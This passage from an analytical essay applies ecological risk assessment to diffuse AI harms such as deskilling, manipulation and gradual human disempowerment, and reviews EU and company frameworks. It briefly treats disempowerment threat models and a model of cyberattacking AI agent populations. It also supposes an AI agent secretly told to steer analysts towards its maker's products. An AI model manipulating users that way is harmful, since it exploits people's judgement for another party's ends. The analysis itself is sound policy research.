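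| Taxpayers | The state's financial dependence on them | Share of public revenue from people's earnings | A state can stay democratic without that dependence |
| Voters | Ability to understand and change the law | Complexity of legislation; how often policy follows public opinion | Laws were complex before AI |

Labour's share has the best baseline because, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, it has stayed near 60% of American GDP for over a century. They acknowledge that we lack an outside reference point for most of the others to judge how well a system serves people.

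The last measure also has historical data. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted. If Gilens and Page are right, an assessment of AI that used 2002 as its baseline would start from a time when most people already had little influence.

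### Objections to the argument

The claim that citizens lose influence when governments depend on them less relies partly on the example of "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and have less need to please taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about how strong that pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that it had this effect after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. A country that protects its institutions before AI replaces much labour may therefore fare better than one that waits.

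Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but omit feedback that could stop it. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition, whereas past technologies provoked conflicts that changed their course. Jedlička expects major unrest over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

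This criticism is fair if the scenario is read as a forecast, but it does less damage to the warning, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, and argue that competition will wear them down. The two sides disagree about whether opposition will keep working, which an assessor can monitor. One possible endpoint has citizens as the entity and their ability to reverse an automated decision or policy as the attribute. A city could record how often residents who object to an AI system in a public service get it changed or removed, and how long that takes. If the success rate falls while the objections are no weaker, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A low number of objections would be weak evidence either way, since people may be satisfied or may have given up.

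It is also unclear how people's conversations with AI affect the power of humanity as a whole. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working without AI, but produce work that departs from the team members' own values, then more and more of the economy's important work could drift away from what people value. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing the values expressed in the two groups' work and tracking which group wins contracts.

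### Attempts to put influence on a scale

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence on a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence over civilisation's direction. It presents the scale as shorthand and does not specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest, so a society ruled by ten people could get the same score as a democracy.

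*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives four requirements for a measure of a person's power. The measure should not depend on a guess about which goals people are likely to have, it should reflect steering rather than luck, its values of zero and one should be meaningful, and it should support an index of how much power someone has lost. An existing measure called POWER averages how well an agent could do across an assumed range of goals, and it fails the first two requirements. For example, a pensioner who receives generous gifts from the state would score highly even if nothing she did made any difference. A strict ranking of who has more power does better, but it leaves many pairs of cases incomparable, so it can't produce a single number or a threshold.

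The most detailed proposal for a whole society is the cultural index in *Memetic Capture* (2026). It has four parts: how much of culture people produce, how much of the selection of content they meaningfully oversee, how much of their social time they spend with other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with a human baseline. These measures are specific enough to criticise. The second treats oversight as meaningful only if people override the algorithm at some minimum rate, which editors could reach by overriding it at random. The third ignores the quality of social time, so an hour with a patient AI tutor lowers the score and an hour of being bullied by other people raises it. The fourth needs a record of human culture from before AI, because a later baseline would already contain AI's influence.

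*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI with three indicators derived from mathematical ecology's models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists use population models to calculate how births, deaths and competition change the number of animals, and ecosystem models to trace effects from one species to another. Applying these models to AI requires deciding what corresponds to an animal, a birth and a death.

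*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Agents gain resources when an attack succeeds, and defences remove some agents. If agents that work together succeed more often, the population has a critical size, below which it shrinks because losses exceed additions and above which it grows rapidly. Animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups can have a similar threshold. The model is deliberately simplified and makes no precise predictions. It also describes the stressor, so an assessor would still need to connect the number of agents to something that people want to protect.

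Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another's opinions. For some strengths of influence, a tiny increase in the share of AI agents moves the whole group from indecision to one of two opposing opinions. Nobody has shown that real societies behave this way. If they do, ten years of stable survey results would give little assurance that opinions will remain stable in the eleventh, and an assessor would learn more from small communities that already contain many AI agents than from a national average.

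## Who chooses the endpoints, and what a result triggers

Deciding whether to study small communities or a national average partly means deciding whose losses count. Ecologists give the job of making that choice and the job of acting on the result to different people, though the two jobs are less distinct than that suggests.

### Who does what in an ecological assessment

According to EPA's *Conducting an Ecological Risk Assessment*, which the agency updated in February 2026, risk managers generally set the goals, scope, budget and timetable, then work with assessors to specify the exact endpoints. A National Academies committee listed questions to answer first, such as whether the law requires officials to weigh costs against benefits, and whether the aim is to protect a resource or to make the best use of it.

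Affected groups have less say in choosing endpoints. EPA said in its 1998 guidelines that its own offices had traditionally chosen them, and that local people had only recently begun to help, mainly in watershed assessments. Outsiders usually approve or refine a proposal. Those who can raise or lower the risk, such as farmers whose fertiliser reaches a bay, may join the management team. But the managers decide how far anyone else takes part, so a manager who expected trouble from fishers could leave them out.

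A hospital that adopts AI could copy this arrangement. Its board would be the manager, outside researchers would be the assessors, and trainees and patients would comment on the endpoints. With a consumer chatbot, the developer often sets the goal, chooses the measure, runs the study and decides what to do about the result. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves and have little expertise in deciding what society should value. The essay also cites researchers who think developers must do most of the work because governments lack the staff and technical knowledge. Both views may be right, since a developer can run a test even if someone else chooses what it measures.

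### Decision rules and response curves

A result may change nothing unless people have agreed what should follow from it. One of EPA's planning methods therefore ends in an "if ... then" rule, which people write before the assessment is complete. The rule specifies a statistic, a level that triggers action, and the options on either side of that level. For trainee radiologists, the rule might be that if their average unaided tumour detection is more than 5 percentage points below that of trainees who learned without AI, the hospital must give them one day a week without it.

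Writing the rule early makes it harder for either side to move the limit after seeing the result. The rule also needs to cover unclear results. If the estimated loss is 4 points but could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12, the hospital might have to pay for a larger study and hold the AI-free day until that study is finished. Otherwise a weak study would let everyone carry on as before.

EPA considers such rules suitable for only some assessments. They work well for screening, where a manager wants to know whether there is a problem at all. When the manager has to compare several options, EPA prefers a response curve, which shows how much harm each level of exposure does and how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose researchers found the following in a group of hospitals (the numbers are invented):

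| Share of scans that trainees read with AI | Tumours they find without it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 55% |

A 5-point limit would allow AI on half the scans and forbid it on three-quarters. It would treat hospitals at 75% and 100% alike, since both fail. The curve shows the manager how much each reduction would help. Cutting AI use from 100% to 75% regains 15 points, while cutting it from 50% to 25% regains only 2, so a health service that can change only one hospital should choose the one that uses AI most.

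EPA has a similar complaint about the ratio of a chemical's concentration to a harmful concentration. A manager can't tell from a drop in the ratio from 25 to 12 how many more fish will survive.

Curves, however, need data at several levels of exposure, and a manager who would rather not act can put off a decision by studying them indefinitely. A fixed rule is better when officials face hundreds of similar cases or have a reason to delay, but somebody still has to put it into force, as the stalled European bee guidance shows.

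### Lackey's critique and the replies

Robert Lackey, a scientist at EPA, thought risk assessment gave people like him too much say over values. He points out in *If Ecological Risk Assessment is the Answer, What is the Question?* (1999) that a risk is by definition a risk of something bad, so the assessment cannot begin until someone decides which changes are bad. That decision "is likely to be the primary political debate". Analysts who make it themselves may use values the public doesn't share.

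Lackey developed the argument in a 1997 debate edited by Power and Adams, in *Perspectives of the Scientific Community on the Status of Ecological Risk Assessment*. Ecology alone cannot establish whether bringing wheat, horses or zebra mussels to North America was good or bad. Lackey also warned that assessors tend to choose problems they can solve, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. One alternative he described was "consequence analysis", in which scientists say what would change and elected officials judge whether the changes are good or bad.

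A consequence analysis might report that trainees found fewer tumours alone and more with AI help, without calling either result a harm. This would be better than a report with "deskilling" in its title, but it only partly solves the problem. A hospital changes in many ways when it adopts AI, and someone still has to choose which changes to describe.

Glenn Suter and Rebecca Efroymson defended risk assessment in the same debate. They wanted the public or its representatives to decide the questions that people plainly see as matters of value, such as whether to let the northern spotted owl go extinct to save loggers' jobs. Scientists would decide the rest, including some value judgements. Choosing whether to survey plants in square plots or along a line, for example, is a value judgement because it puts efficiency first, but no citizens' council wants to make it. Suter and Efroymson said the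 distinction was relatively simple in practice, and that managers take part in problem formulation so that people with authority over the larger choices make them.

C. J. Van Leeuwen of the Dutch environment ministry argued that policymakers, not ecotoxicologists, should decide what to protect and to what extent. Peter Calow and Valery Forbes gave science a larger role when the target is a particular population, because population theory can identify what that population needs to persist. They thought the theory was less decisive about which species to protect.

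These replies are convincing about the spotted owl, but less so about choices that look technical and turn out to matter. EPA's scientists chose to protect 95% of aquatic genera, and a group of bee experts chose a 7% threshold, both largely by judgement. Those choices aren't efficient or inefficient in the way that a survey method is. EPA's guidelines also blur the division of labour, because managers decide whether a harmful effect is acceptable, but assessors decide how harmful it is, often by professional judgement.

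The standard of proof is another example. Suter and Efroymson noted that supporters of strict regulation want proof of safety before anyone acts, while opponents want proof of harm before anyone restricts the action. They thought assessors should demand neither, and should weigh the evidence and let the manager decide how sure to be. A simple calculation shows why this is the manager's choice. Let p be the probability that a tool is harmful, F the cost of withdrawing a harmless tool, and M the cost of keeping a harmful one. Withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × M. Withdrawal is therefore cheaper when

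p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless withdrawal, the manager should withdraw the tool once the probability of harm passes 10%. Someone who insists on being 95% sure of harm first is assuming that a needless withdrawal is 19 times as bad as a missed harm. That may be true of a tool that saves many lives, but a statistician shouldn't settle the question by using 95% out of habit.

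In a workable version of the separation, assessors publish each choice that would change the conclusion, along with the result under at least one alternative. Managers then have to choose publicly. The assessment still involves value judgments, but a critic like Lackey could at least see whose they were.

### What current AI rules name

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to an endpoint for autonomy. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban specifies an entity and an attribute and carries a heavy penalty, but it defines the limit only with the words "appreciably" and "significant".

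Article 14 covers the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. A warning in the manual might meet this duty, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The Act's most precise number describes the stressor. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) explains that a general-purpose model can face additional duties because its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can check that figure easily, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's judgement has got worse.

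Developers can show that they meet those duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. Its safety chapter makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. Each developer sets its own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health and democratic processes, but the code provides no endpoints for them.

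Companies change their frameworks often, so the version matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. To qualify, a risk had to be measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow loss of skill that people could reverse with practice would fail the last test, however many people it affected. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, while calling its approach exploratory.

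The newest voluntary commitments in the United States are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire their auditors before they know the standards. The reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves and do not specify a group of users or a change in those users.

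| Instrument | Entity | Attribute | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A person or group | Ability to make an informed decision | In words only | Ban; fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Awareness of overreliance | None | The developer must change the design |
| EU code of practice, on manipulation | Large populations; high-stakes decision-makers | Beliefs and behaviour | Set by each developer, mainly for the model's capabilities | The developer must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
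| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | None for diffuse harms | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | People in high-stakes situations | Beliefs and behaviour | Substantial change leading to severe harm, with no number | Safety review before release |
| US commitments, terms reported in December 2026 | None | None | None | None tied to a result, though the companies agreed to hire outside auditors |

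None of these instruments sets a number for a change in people, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests why. It argues that much AI policy begins with a dangerous capability and works forward to possible harms, when it should begin with the harm and work back. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, although run-down public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. An "if ... then" rule about a model's capabilities could also overlook causes of harm, because the model may pass while its users are harmed by long conversations that no test covered. However, the fault lies in what such rules measure, so an "if ... then" rule triggered by the unaided skill of trainees would avoid it.

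### Asking the experts, and reading company documents

Before writing endpoints for diffuse harms, lawmakers would have to decide which harms deserve the effort. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts a version of that question in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts judged how likely and severe 24 risks were, who was most vulnerable to them, and who was responsible for dealing with them.

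On average, the experts surveyed gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Two experts could therefore give the same estimate while one imagined a financial crash and the other a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not be equivalent, and describe the results as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

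Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth by severity. This may be because only experts in a given risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something people cared about. That seems plausible for a harm with few deaths and no obvious price. A lawmaker who used only the severity ranking would probably give overreliance low priority.

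The study also shows that experts can disagree about what they are rating when the entity at risk isn't defined. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale didn't cover harms to AI systems. Experts struggled to adapt the scale and disagreed about whether they were rating harm to the systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. Questions about "autonomy" could easily cause the same confusion, and people would be less likely to notice it.

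The Delphi study is most useful for deciding who should act. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Milan Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework in 2025 to judge how well a country could withstand harm from AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to companies that supply AI agents, providing one way to assess whether they meet their responsibility.

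Their version has 16 indicators. Some concern what makes society more vulnerable, such as how much agents may do without approval and whether the company presents them as employees. Others concern how people cope with agent failures or prevent them, for example by having outsiders attack the system before release. Simons and colleagues tried the framework on 21 public Microsoft documents. They searched for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

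Microsoft's documents covered the indicators best where safety also helps sell the product, as with security tools and checks on an agent's identity. They were weaker on compensation for people harmed, public incident reports, and limits the company commits to in advance. Counting mentions alone would have suggested that the documents were strong on limits, because the indicator for risk thresholds had more matching passages than any other.

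Simons and colleagues state that they measured what Microsoft discloses. A company may have safeguards it doesn't publish, or publish safeguards it doesn't use. The indicators also describe safeguards without measuring outcomes, like a study that describes a dam and its fish ladder but doesn't count the salmon. They propose checking whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. That would help with sudden failures, but a gradual loss of judgement may never produce an incident to report.

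### The rights-based objection

Some people would reject the idea that any loss of autonomy is tolerable. The draft endpoint for expert analysts allowed an AI agent's lean to influence them up to 10 percentage points more than a human colleague's. Suppose a seed company secretly told its agent to favour the company's own products. The analysts would have a fair complaint even if this moved their decisions by only 2 points, or not at all, because someone had tried to use them.

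Orwat and colleagues distinguish risk-based from rights-based regulation. A risk-based regulator concentrates on the most dangerous uses, partly to save resources and avoid stifling innovation, while a rights-based one applies its rules regardless of the presumed level of risk. The right to human dignity, which is inviolable under German and EU law, forbids treating people as mere objects for other people's purposes. On that view, there is no acceptable level of manipulation, just as there is no acceptable level of fraud.

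But a ban still needs evidence. Even if a right is inviolable, regulators have to decide what violates it, and Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet defined dignity precisely enough to assess AI systems against it. Without criteria for when manipulation or humiliation has occurred, regulators' decisions will be arbitrary and companies will not know what to avoid. The ban in Article 5 applies only when a system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so regulators enforcing it have to judge the size of an effect. They can't rely on complaints alone, because people often don't notice the influence, as the trial of expert analysts suggested.

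The objection is right about deliberate manipulation, where the law can forbid the conduct whatever the size of its effect. An inspector could look for the hidden instruction in the company's files, and the company would be guilty even if the agent persuaded nobody. A zero limit on effects would work badly, since no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Such a limit also makes little sense for skills that fade because a tool is convenient. No one has wronged a radiologist who gets out of practice, but her patients still need someone to decide how much loss of skill is too much.

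### Who holds the data

Inspectors can demand a file, but measuring harm across a population also requires information on how people use AI. AI companies hold most of that information, so they can define the harm by deciding what to count. The study of disempowerment in Claude.ai conversations used the conversation as its entity and deliberately excluded most loss of skill. The researchers explained both choices, but outsiders could not rerun the analysis with a different definition.

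The period a measure covers also affects the result. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for ChatGPT users with possible signs of emotional attachment covers a single week. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%, which would mean a small group is in serious difficulty. If different people show them every week and the number of users stays the same, the yearly figure is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, about one user in thirteen. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and only OpenAI has the records to calculate it.

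Companies have good reasons not to hand over private conversations, but outsiders could write the definition and have the company apply it to its own records, while an auditor checks a sample. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Extending that duty to the developers of all widely used chatbots would let researchers test definitions the developers did not choose. Researchers would need to set those definitions in advance and keep them for several years, because a company that redefines "attachment" in each report can hide a trend.

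Conversation logs also don't show what people can do without the AI. Hospitals, schools and licensing bodies are better placed to measure this unaided skill, and they can set an endpoint for it without a developer's cooperation.
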